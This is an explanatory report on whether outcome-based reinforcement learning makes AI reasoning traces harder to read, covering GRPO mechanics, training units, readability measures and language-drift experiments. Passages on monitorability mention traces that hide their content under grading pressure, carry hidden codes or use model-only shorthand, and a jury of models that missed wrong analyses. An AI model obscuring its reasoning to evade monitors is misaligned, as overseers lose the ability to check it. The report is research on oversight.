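# Does the readability of AI reasoning traces decline as outcome-based reinforcement learning runs longer? The measured trends

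## What outcome-based training rewards, and why the reasoning text may change

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run to thousands of words on a hard problem. According to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to succeed with this approach, and the rest of the industry soon followed. The main technique behind these models is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

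People also read the traces, and developers run automated monitors over them to catch mistakes, cheating and unsanctioned plans. This monitoring works only while the text is understandable, which isn't guaranteed. R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek model, switched between English and Chinese mid-trace, and OpenAI's o3 came to use ordinary English words in senses that outsiders struggle to pin down. Both models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Whether more of that training makes traces progressively harder to read is an empirical question, but the measurements are hard to interpret without some idea of what the training does to text.

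### One training step

Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the end result. In Lambert's example, the model must add up all prime numbers below 20. It writes some working and puts its final number in a box, and a short program compares that number with the correct answer, 77. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, "regardless of how the model arrived at it". For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. When a program does the checking, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

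DeepSeek published the details of a full-scale run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step took 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 separate attempts at each, 512 in all. A rule-based checker scored every attempt for a correct answer, and added an equally weighted reward for putting the working between the right tags. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its *advantage* was

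$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

that is, how far its reward stood above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. The update then adjusted the model's weights so that attempts with a positive advantage became more probable and attempts with a negative one less so. R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps. DeepSeek left the reasoning itself unconstrained on purpose, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back.

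Suppose a group contains only four attempts at the primes question. The first lists the eight primes and adds them up in full sentences, reaching 77. The second reads "2 3 5 7 → 17, 那么 11 13 → 41, overshine 17 19 → 77 done". Its arithmetic is correct, but it contains a stray Chinese word (meaning "then") and an English-looking word with no clear meaning. The third is clear but counts 1 as a prime and reaches 78. The fourth is both garbled and wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the two correct traces equally and penalises the two wrong ones equally, regardless of how readable they are.

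### Why the wording can move anyway

A reward that ignores style does not by itself push style in any direction. If garbled traces are right exactly as often as clear ones, their advantages average out to zero and the share of garbled traces stays the same, apart from chance variation. Chance can still matter because the advantage applies to the whole attempt. A correct trace raises the probability of everything in it, including any odd words. With 16 attempts per question, a strange phrase will sometimes appear by luck in more of the right answers than the wrong ones, and the reward includes nothing to remove it.

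A systematic link between style and success has a larger effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, describes this effect with a formula from population genetics. Under GRPO, a behaviour that appears in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts, with mean advantage $\bar{A}$, is reinforced in each batch in proportion to $\pi \cdot \bar{A}$. For example, if garbled traces are right 60% of the time and clear ones 40%, and half of all traces are garbled, the garbled traces have a mean advantage of 0.2 and the product is 0.1. If only 1% are garbled, the product is about 0.004, some 25 times smaller, because there are so few garbled traces to reinforce. At 99% it is again about 0.004, because garbled traces then score barely above the group average. On these assumptions, an unreadable habit would spread slowly at first, then quickly, then level off once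 few clear traces remained.

Real runs may be less regular. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked three features of a model's internal activity over 20 steps of GRPO training on grade-school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which it moved, but the size and path of the change differed between features. The features levelled off early even though accuracy on the training problems kept improving. These features were patterns inside the network rather than habits of wording, and 20 steps is a very short run, so the result supports the mechanism more than it supports any forecast about prose.

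The correlation could just as well favour clear writing. A model produces each word from the words before it, so a muddled intermediate step may derail later ones. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also derives a result in which correct but specialized ways of expressing a solution lose ground to ones that work across more questions. This would discourage a garbled shorthand that helps on only a few problems, but encourage one that helps on all of them. Theory alone does not settle whether the correlation favours clear or garbled writing. Researchers have only begun to measure such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) offers a framework for doing so and describes the existing debate as mostly qualitative.

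### What the KL penalty, fine-tuning and safety training do to the text

Most training recipes contain other parts that act on wording, and any of them can mask or mimic an effect of the outcome reward.

The KL penalty (named after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure of difference between probability distributions) penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. A reference model that learned from human writing gives "overshine" a tiny probability, so the penalty grows if the model in training comes to favour the word. This tends to keep the text near ordinary language, but only as a by-product, because the penalty also applies to useful new habits such as double-checking a sum. How well it protects readability also depends on how readable the reference model's own writing is. In the *DeepSeek-R1*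 runs the penalty had a small weight, 0.001, and the engineers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, reasoning that over thousands of steps the model may need to move far from its starting point. Replacing the reference this way slows drift within each 400-step stretch but doesn't limit the total drift over the 26 stretches of R1-Zero's training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts word by word, so it directly shifts the model's wording towards that of the examples. Before the reinforcement learning for R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek prepared a set of readable traces for fine-tuning, which it called cold-start data. It sampled traces from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had another language model rewrite them in the language of the question. Human annotators supplied the conversational,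 first-person style for the rewriting and checked the results. A model that starts from such data may write clearly at release regardless of how the outcome reward affects its prose. Fine-tuning on unreadable examples would have the opposite effect.

Safety training is later training meant to shape a model's conduct, for instance by making it refuse dangerous requests. Its effect on the trace depends on whether the grader assesses the trace. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used a learned grader for helpfulness that assessed only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate grader for harmlessness assessed the entire response, including the reasoning. Grading the reasoning for harmlessness favours traces that look harmless, and it can change what they disclose while leaving the sentences fluent. OpenAI aims not to grade traces during reinforcement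 learning. After discovering that it had accidentally done so with several models, the company found no clear loss in its ability to monitor them, but it still expects enough pressure of this kind to cause one.

### Readability, faithfulness and monitorability

Readability, which many papers call legibility, is how well an outside reader can follow a trace. Definitions vary, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some researchers ask people to judge the text while others ask an AI model. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give one of the more precise definitions in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, where they score traces from 0 to 4. Gibberish gets 0, as does a trace in a different language from the prompt, and text that is easy to follow from start to finish gets 4. The score doesn't measure the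 quality of the reasoning, so a trace that pursues a wrong idea can still get a 4 if a reader can follow it.

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model may instead settle on an answer first and then write plausible working to fit. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two other ways a trace can be unfaithful: the words can support a computation they do not describe, or they can carry a hidden code. In all three cases, the trace can still be well written. DeepSeek cautioned that the vivid first-person style of R1's traces reflects the company's engineering and may lead to unwarranted trust from users.

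Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from a trace what a model is doing or will do. Some definitions, such as the one in the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), also count actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability depends on the overseer as much as on the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where a trace reads well but monitoring fails. A DeepSeek model examining code for security holes explained that null characters embedded in the input would make the program reserve too little memory, so that copying the text would overflow the space. The explanation is easy for a programmer to follow, but it is wrong because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A jury of three OpenAI models, which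 had the code, the trace and the reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Two human reviews rejected it. Across the three models studied, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models but called its traces legible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two proxies for monitorability, which are how much a model can do without a trace and how far it can control what its trace shows. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase this control. A model could improve at both and still write flawless English, so a report of falling monitorability is not a measurement of readability.

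### Three possible curves

Training software can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run. Researchers can score the readability of traces from each checkpoint and plot the scores against the amount of reinforcement learning, which gives a dose-response curve. The possible answers to whether readability declines with longer training correspond to different shapes of this curve.

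In a steady decline, readability falls without leveling off, so the latest checkpoint is the least readable. We would expect this if garbled wording kept earning more reward than clear wording, or if drift in the wording accumulated.

In a plateau, readability falls and then levels off or, in the mildest case, stays level from the start. Accuracy may well keep rising in the meantime. Selection produces a plateau once a habit has spread to almost every trace. A KL penalty with a fixed reference can produce one sooner, at the point where the penalty for further drift cancels the gain in reward.

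Recovery is a U-shaped trend in which readability falls and then rises again *while the same outcome-based training continues*. Many apparent recoveries don't meet that condition. If the developers pause halfway to fine-tune on tidy examples, the rise that follows comes from the fine-tuning.

Existing claims about monitorability point to more than one of these shapes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites earlier work in which extended training often led to plateaus or regression, whereas OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found no meaningful degradation from reinforcement learning at what was then frontier scale. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can show that readability itself fell, but a fall is consistent with all three shapes. Telling them apart requires several checkpoints in between and a long enough run, since a U-shaped curve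 that stops at its lowest point looks the same as a steady decline.

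## Choosing the two axes: how much training, and how readable

A dose-response curve needs one number for the amount of training and another for readability. Researchers have several candidates for each, and the choice can change the shape of the curve. Suppose a readability score is 90 at step 1,000 and loses five points with every doubling of training, reaching 85 at step 2,000, 80 at 4,000 and 75 at 8,000. The scores drop quickly and then flatten, much like a plateau, when plotted against the step number, but they fall in a straight line when plotted against its logarithm.

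Researchers who study how accuracy grows with training often measure training on a logarithmic scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for example, fits an S-shaped curve to pass rates against the logarithm of compute. That curve describes accuracy on test questions, and readability may not follow the same shape.

### Steps, traces and tokens

Steps are the easiest unit to report because training software logs them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek paper, defines a step for R1-Zero as one update of the model's weights. The whole run took 10,400 steps of 512 traces each, or about 5.3 million traces. DeepSeek generated the traces in rounds of 8,192, split each round at random into 16 batches and made one update per batch. A team that counted each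 round as a step would log the same run as 650 steps.

Step counts are most misleading when batch sizes differ. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) ran GRPO for 3,000 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 4 questions per step and 4 attempts at each. That makes 16 traces per step and 48,000 in total. R1-Zero generated that many in its first 94 steps.

Even for a single run, the step count is a poor measure of the amount of training if the batch size is unknown. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research organization Epoch AI, estimated the cost of R1-Zero before DeepSeek had disclosed its batch size. It took about 8,000 steps from the figures in DeepSeek's paper and assumed 65,536 traces per step, by analogy with DeepSeek's earlier work. The result was about 2 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of generated text. With the actual 512 traces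 per step, the same calculation gives about 16 billion, 128 times fewer. Epoch AI had flagged the batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty.

Counting traces removes the batch-size problem, but the model learns nothing from many of them. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, or all 16 succeed, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the outcome reward doesn't change the weights. A run on problems that are far too hard can therefore use many traces and barely change the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives this as the reason a Gemma model that rarely solved its training problems drifted less than a Llama model that solved more of them.

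Traces also vary in length, and only a token count reflects that. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 afterward. The remaining 2,200 steps were 21% of the run, but they held a larger share of its text. From the length curve in the original January 2025 paper, Epoch AI read a mean of about 4,000 tokens over the run and about 8,000 by the end. Taking 4,000 as the mean before the cap rose and 8,000 as the mean after it, the last stretch's share of all tokens was

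$$\frac{2{,}200 \times 8{,}000}{8{,}200 \times 4{,}000 + 2{,}200 \times 8{,}000} \approx 0.35$$

The true share is probably higher than 35%, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports a significant jump in response length at step 8,200. If the mean after the jump was 12,000 tokens, the share would be 45%. Using the lower figure, the whole run generated about 26 billion tokens. The small GSM8K run had a cap of 256 tokens per response, so it can't have generated more than about 12 million. How much bigger R1-Zero's run was depends heavily on the unit:

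| Unit | R1-Zero | Small GSM8K run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,400 | 3,000 | 3.5 |
| Traces | 5.3 million | 48,000 | 111 |
| Tokens | about 26 billion | at most 12 million | roughly 2,000 or more |

The choice between steps and tokens also matters within a run. If R1-Zero's readability had fallen only after step 8,200, the fall would span a fifth of the graph's width in steps but over a third in tokens, so it would look more gradual in tokens.

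Token counts are a misleading measure of training when traces grow for reasons that have little to do with learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that lengthens responses during training, especially wrong ones. A run with this bias uses more tokens than a run without it, even if both models learn the same amount. Length may also affect how readable a trace is, in which case a token axis would mix the effect of length with the effect of training.

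### Computing hours

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. That comes to 101,000 GPU hours, or \$202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of \$2 per GPU hour. GPU hours are a good measure of what a run cost because they cover everything the chips do, including generating the traces and updating the weights.

Computing hours are a poor measure of how much training a model received if the runs differ in model size, hardware or software. A larger model needs more computing for every token, so it can use more hours than a small one while training on far fewer traces. Long traces also need disproportionately more computing, because the model looks back over all the earlier text as it writes each new token. Epoch AI estimated that at 4,000 tokens, this step took about as much arithmetic as the rest of R1-Zero's network.

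The choice between hours and steps may matter less within one run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) plots test scores from the same runs both ways. Each step took longer as traces grew, but log hours rose almost linearly with log steps, and the two plots supported similar conclusions. The relationship might be less regular in a run with an abrupt jump in trace length, like R1-Zero's.

### Distance from the starting model, and reward gained

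Steps, traces, tokens and hours all measure the inputs to training, but two other candidates measure its results. One is the distance between the trained model and its starting point, usually measured as a KL divergence, the same quantity the KL penalty uses. This helps when comparing runs with different learning rates, since a thousand large updates can move a model much further than a thousand small ones.

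However, distance doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so useful new habits increase it just as invented words do. If the readability measure is based on wording, both axes also partly measure the same change in wording, so some correlation between them is built in. The KL term in the training log can be a misleading measure of distance, because in R1-Zero's run it would restart from zero each time the engineers replaced the reference model.

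The other way to measure training is by reward gained or accuracy on test questions, which is useful for comparing training methods at equal skill. Sullivan and Koller, for example, paired checkpoints from reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning that had similar scores, so that they would not mistake a difference in skill for a difference in readability.

But reward can stop rising long before training ends. On the MATH benchmark, which sorts its problems into five difficulty levels, R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, accuracy climbed from about 55% to 90%. If the horizontal axis were accuracy on easy problems, most of the run would be squeezed against the right-hand edge, and any change in readability there would look sudden.

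A gain in reward can also come from something trivial. A small Qwen model that Sullivan and Koller used as a starting point kept writing new questions after it had answered the one it was given. About two-thirds of its later gain in accuracy came from learning to stop after its answer. When a learned model gives the reward, a gain may not reflect better performance. In a DeepSeek experiment with its helpfulness grader, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell.

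For a single run, tokens or traces are usually the best unit, with steps shown alongside so that readers can locate changes in the recipe. None of the six units is reliable for comparing models from different companies.

### Five measures of readability

There is no direct measurement of how far a model's text has moved from human language. Sullivan and Koller do offer an exact definition. For a model $\pi$, they define language drift as

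$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\left(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of traces and answers that human language would produce for a prompt $x$, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's distribution is from it. The definition averages this over prompts. Nobody has the human distribution, so the value can't be computed, and Sullivan and Koller treat it only as a theoretical quantity. Even if it could be computed, it wouldn't measure only readability. The distribution includes answers, so a model that solves problems most people get wrong has drifted by this definition even if its traces read exactly as before.

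Trend studies therefore rely on substitutes. Each one detects some kinds of unreadable text and gives a good score to others.

The target-language share is the fraction of a trace's words that are in the intended language. DeepSeek used it both as a measurement and, in R1's training, as a reward. It detects Chinese words in an English trace, but English nonsense scores 100%. For example, the evaluation organization METR uncovered a fragment of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, reproduced by Sullivan and Koller, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", which contain only English words. The ratio can also understate readability, since a bilingual reader may have no trouble with a trace that mixes languages. Sullivan and Koller question how far language mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people switch languages in ordinary conversation.

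The share of non-Latin tokens is a simpler measure because it counts tokens in Chinese, Cyrillic or any other script outside the Latin alphabet without identifying the language of each word. A trace that reads "entonces the sum wird 41, donc add 17" mixes four languages but has no non-Latin tokens. Clear algebra with many Greek letters may score worse than this trace, depending on how the researchers treat symbols.

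The rate of unusual words compares how often a word appears in traces with how often it appears in ordinary web text. A word that appears 5 times per million words on the web and 500 times per million in traces is overused by a factor of 100. This works well for odd vocabulary but not for ordinary words with altered meanings. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a small Llama model solving a word problem about grooming a dog referred to the cost of the grooming as the cost of the dog. That phrase could easily mislead a reader, even though none of its words is rare. Overuse also doesn't always make text harder to read. Over R1-Zero's training, words such as "however", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times more frequent, but a trace full of them can be clear.

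Answer guessing tests whether another model can follow the reasoning. In Sullivan and Koller's version, three small language models see between none and the first nine-tenths of a trace and try to guess the answer it leads to. They don't see the question, so they can't solve the problem themselves. A guess counts as right if it matches the answer given by the model that wrote the trace, even if that answer is wrong. If the final number appears early in a trace, the guesser can score well by copying it, even when the trace is gibberish. Scores can also be low for a clear trace if the decisive step comes at the end or the mathematics is too hard for the guesser.

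A judge model is a language model prompted to rate the text, as with Google DeepMind's 0-to-4 scale. Its score is the only one of the five measures that can respond to grammar, logic and vocabulary together. But a model may be able to read what a person cannot. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted language models to compress text into a form that people can't read but models can still use. A judge that can decode such shorthand may rate it as easy to follow. Answer guessing has the same weakness. Whether this matters depends on who is supposed to read the traces, since a developer who relies entirely on automated monitors may care only whether models can read them.

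### A checklist for published curves

- Find the batch size and the typical trace length, and convert steps into traces and tokens before comparing two runs.
- If the curve seems to flatten, replot it against the logarithm of training. A real plateau stays flat through further doublings.
- Look for changes to the recipe partway through. R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" spiked after step 8,000, and its length cap doubled at step 8,200, so a change in its wording around that point may owe more to the cap than to accumulated training.
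- Check that every checkpoint answered the same questions, and what kind of questions they were. DeepSeek reports poor readability in R1-Zero's traces. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), from the organization behind a benchmark of visual puzzles, found "little to no evidence of incoherence" when the model worked on those puzzles, although its output averaged 11,000 tokens.
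- Check that the sampling settings stayed the same. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 for R1's second stage of reinforcement learning because higher values produced incoherent text. Removing the randomness altogether isn't a safe alternative, since DeepSeek found that this caused more repetition and large differences between checkpoints.
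- For answer guessing or a judge's score, check that the same model scored every checkpoint with the same instructions, and that someone compared its scores with those of human readers.
- Count the checkpoints, the traces behind each point and the number of separate runs. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, researchers measured pass rates every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out questions. At that spacing R1-Zero's run would have 104 points. Sullivan and Koller repeated each of their training setups five times with different random seeds, which gives some idea of how much the result varies by chance.
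- Read a few traces from early and late checkpoints. If the late ones are hard to follow and the score hasn't moved, the measure is looking for the wrong kind of unreadability.

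## Language mixing over training steps, and what a language reward or readable starting data changes

Language mixing is the easiest kind of unreadability to track during training, because a short script can count the words in each language at every checkpoint. DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's occasional mixing of English and Chinese to its base model, whose training data covered several languages, especially those two. *DeepSeek-R1* has no curve for this mixing, so it isn't known whether the mixing grew over R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps.

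The published curve of language consistency comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on the same cold-start data as R1. DeepSeek put it through reinforcement learning with and without an extra reward for staying in one language. Language consistency fell gradually without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek reports the direction of these changes but not their size, and mentions no repeat runs. The experiment is good evidence that language mixing can build up over training steps, though we can infer little from it about how fast.

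### How language rewards work

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is simply the target-language share of the trace:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{target-language words in the trace}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

DeepSeek adds the language reward directly to the rest of the reward. Suppose the target language is English and the model makes four attempts at a question. Two are correct, one written entirely in English and the other 70% in English. The other two are wrong, with the same split. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all four, the totals are 2.0, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.7. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.25, +0.67, −0.67 and −1.25. The correct mixed trace outscores the wrong trace written entirely in English. Training reinforces the mixed trace, but only about half as strongly as the correct trace in English.

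The language reward has more influence when every attempt is correct, because the accuracy rewards are then equal and only the language rewards differ. If three correct attempts are entirely in English and a fourth is 70% English, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantage would be the same if the language reward had a tenth of the weight.

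When language mixing does affect accuracy, the size of the language reward matters. A trace that is 70% English loses 0.3 of DeepSeek's language reward, so mixing raises the total reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than roughly 30 percentage points. Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, was trained with a weaker incentive. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bonus of 0.1 for a response in the target language, which would lower the threshold to about 10 points.

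In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a much harsher rule to train a model called M-Thinker. A response scores −1 if a language detector finds any language other than the question's in the trace or the answer. Otherwise, a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores between 1 and 2, depending on how closely its intermediate results match those of a correct English trace. The table shows the reward under each scheme if the detectors work properly.

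| Attempt | DeepSeek | Magistral-style bonus | M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in the target language | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1 to 2 |
| Correct, 70% in the target language | 1.7 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Wrong, all in the target language | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only M-Thinker's rule ranks a wrong answer in the right language above a correct answer in a mixture.

### When a run switches language

The most detailed numbers on language drift come from small models trained to reason in languages other than English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K word problems translated into Ukrainian, rewarding only correct answers. The share of Ukrainian words in the model's traces rose briefly. Then, between about steps 100 and 250, the traces switched to English while accuracy jumped. On test problems, the finished model wrote 0.3% of its words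 in Ukrainian and 96.8% in English.

This looks much more like the selection curve from population genetics, with its slow start and rapid middle, than the gradual slope in DeepSeek's ablation. A share of 0.3% can hardly fall further, so a plateau at that level doesn't show whether other aspects of readability are still changing.

The proposed explanation is that English attempts were correct more often, so they earned higher advantages, and each update made English more likely. A test on a larger model supports this. After a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model drifted to English during training on Chinese problems, the researchers gave it the same questions in both languages. Of the problems it solved when asked in Chinese, it also solved 95.7% when asked in English. The share of all problems it solved only when asked in English fell from 35.8% before training to 9.9% afterward. The model seems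 to have learned to use its existing English reasoning on Chinese questions.

If that is right, the drift should depend on how much better a model reasons in English, and the number of steps alone should predict little. Results from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Korean GSM8K problems support this. Its traces were 94.3% Korean after 1,000 steps and 94.0% after 2,000. With harder problems added to the training set, the Korean share at 2,000 steps was 14.5%. On MATH500, a harder test, adding those problems gave traces that were 2.1% Korean and accuracy of 46.7%, compared with 27.1% without them.

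The outcome also varied by model and language in ways that are hard to predict. With the same training method, the Llama model kept 84.1% of its words in Thai but almost none in Ukrainian, while the Qwen model kept 99.3% in Ukrainian but only 8.3% in Thai. A small OLMo model, trained mostly on English, ended below 15% in all five languages tested. Size didn't prevent the problem. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo fell to 0.3% in Chinese and 0.2% in Korean, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama stayed above 90% in both.

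Sampling temperature also affected language mixing. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 in the Ukrainian run left 81.2% of the words in Ukrainian without any language reward, although accuracy was 5 points lower. The model probably tried English less often at the lower temperature, so training had fewer successful English outputs to reinforce. A flat curve may therefore reflect a low sampling temperature as much as stable language.

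Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, saw no switch away from Greek. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek when the question was in Greek, then ran reinforcement learning on it with several rewards. In the run without a language reward, 98.0% of traces were in Greek at the start and 98.2% at the end. They contrast this with the M-Thinker experiments, where they report that an accuracy-only reward reduced language consistency to zero in a much smaller model.

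There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. The Greek run was very short, with 16,000 traces, about as many as R1-Zero generated in 31 steps. Switching to English would also have barely raised this model's accuracy reward. The original Qwen scored 77.2% on questions from a Greek test when it reasoned in English, and the best of the fine-tuned versions that reasoned in Greek scored 76.5%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used only one random seed for each reward and don't claim that the result holds elsewhere.

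The large changes in the Greek study were in format. The share of responses without the requested answer line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, and the share in which the answer ran into the reasoning section fell from 3.5% to zero. A control run with random rewards barely changed either figure.

A language can also spread through reasoning traces even if it doesn't help the model reason. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on a mixture of two behaviours. In one, the model reasons in English, answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses questions labelled B. In the other, it reasons in Chinese, refuses A questions and answers B questions correctly. The questions differ only in their label. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. On B questions,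 only the Chinese behaviour earns reward, so training should shift the traces to Chinese even though the reward doesn't depend on language. As this account predicts, training on either label ruined performance on the other. Because the researchers built the link between Chinese and success into the model, their experiment doesn't show how often such links arise naturally.

### Readable starting data without a language reward

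To reduce the language mixing seen in R1-Zero, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's starting model on thousands of cold-start examples with a conversational style and included the language reward in both stages of reinforcement learning. It also added another round of fine-tuning between the two stages, so comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

The 7B ablation isolates only the effect of the language reward. Both runs started from a model trained on the cold-start data, and the language still drifted in the run without the reward. The data evidently doesn't prevent drift, but it may slow it. Testing this would require matching runs on a model not trained on the data, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports none. The ablation also measures only which language the words are in, so it doesn't show whether the conversational style of the cold-start data survives long training without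 further fine-tuning.

Later experiments on small models fill part of this gap. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 550,000 examples, including 50,000 in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. On MMATH, a multilingual mathematics test, the fine-tuned model wrote between 59% and 97% of its reasoning steps in the language of the question, depending on the language. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, this fell to between 0% and 3%. Most of the fine-tuning examples were in English, which may have made it easier for the model to revert to English.

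Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, found much the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Before they trained it, 19.3% of its traces on MMATH were in the question's language. They first taught it to reason in the target languages, then trained it for accuracy alone, after which the share was 1.3%.

A language reward can work without a cold start. In the same study, Liu and colleagues skipped the cold start for two Qwen3 models and added a Magistral-style bonus of 0.1. The share rose from 0.0% to 99.9% in both models.

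Starting data is still useful because a language reward can only reinforce traces that the model produces. If all 16 attempts at a Korean question are in English, they get the same language reward, which cancels out. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned M-Thinker on about 20,000 examples so that some attempts would qualify. The two Qwen3 models must have produced enough target-language attempts during training without this step.

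Using both remedies doesn't guarantee that a model will reason in the requested language. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the cold start and the 0.1 bonus, and it learned to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese and Thai. In Korean it answered 38.9% of the MMATH questions correctly, but none of those correct responses were in Korean. The bonus may have been too small to offset the accuracy the model would lose by switching from English. But that doesn't explain why the bonus was large enough for Japanese and Thai, in which the original model was just as weak.

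### What the reward costs in accuracy

DeepSeek's slight loss on coding is at the low end of the losses reported with a language reward. In the multilingual experiments, models with a language reward scored 6 to 11 points lower than models that were free to switch to English. The language reward in the Ukrainian run was half the share of Ukrainian words, and the other runs used a bonus of 0.1. The MMATH figures are averages over the five languages.

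| Model and test | Accuracy without language reward | Accuracy with it | Target-language share, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Ukrainian GSM8K | 70.9% | 62.5% | 0.3%, 81.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MMATH (Wang and colleagues) | 32.9% | 26.8% | 1%, 93% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MMATH (Wang and colleagues) | 40.0% | 31.8% | 7%, 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMATH (Liu and colleagues) | 48.1% | 36.7% | 0.0%, 99.9% |
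| Qwen3-4B, MMATH (Liu and colleagues) | 63.0% | 55.6% | 0.0%, 99.9% |

The last column can't be compared across studies, because the Ukrainian experiment counted words, Wang and colleagues counted reasoning steps, and Liu and colleagues judged whole traces.

Models trained with the language reward still improved. The Llama model scored about 54% on Ukrainian problems before training, so it gained roughly half as much as it would have by switching to English.

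Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from requiring too much of the target language too early in training. Wang and colleagues started by rewarding correct traces with as little as 10% of their steps in the target language. They raised the requirement by 10 points whenever 90% of the correct, properly formatted traces met it, up to a limit of 95%. Their 4-billion-parameter model ended with 97.5% of its steps in the target language and an average accuracy of 33.0%, about the same as the model that had switched to English. When they replaced the rising threshold with a reward proportional to the target-language share, as in DeepSeek's formula but with a tenth of the weight, the share rose faster but accuracy was lower at every point in training.

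Liu and colleagues closed most of the gap another way. They also trained the model to translate questions, and when every attempt in the target language failed, they had it try again with the opening of a correct English solution as a hint. Their two Qwen3 models reached 47.4% and 63.7% with almost no language switching. The accuracy loss therefore appears to reflect weak reasoning in the target language, which better training can improve. DeepSeek's small loss fits this explanation, since its models had been trained on a lot of English and Chinese.

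### Passing the language check with unreadable text

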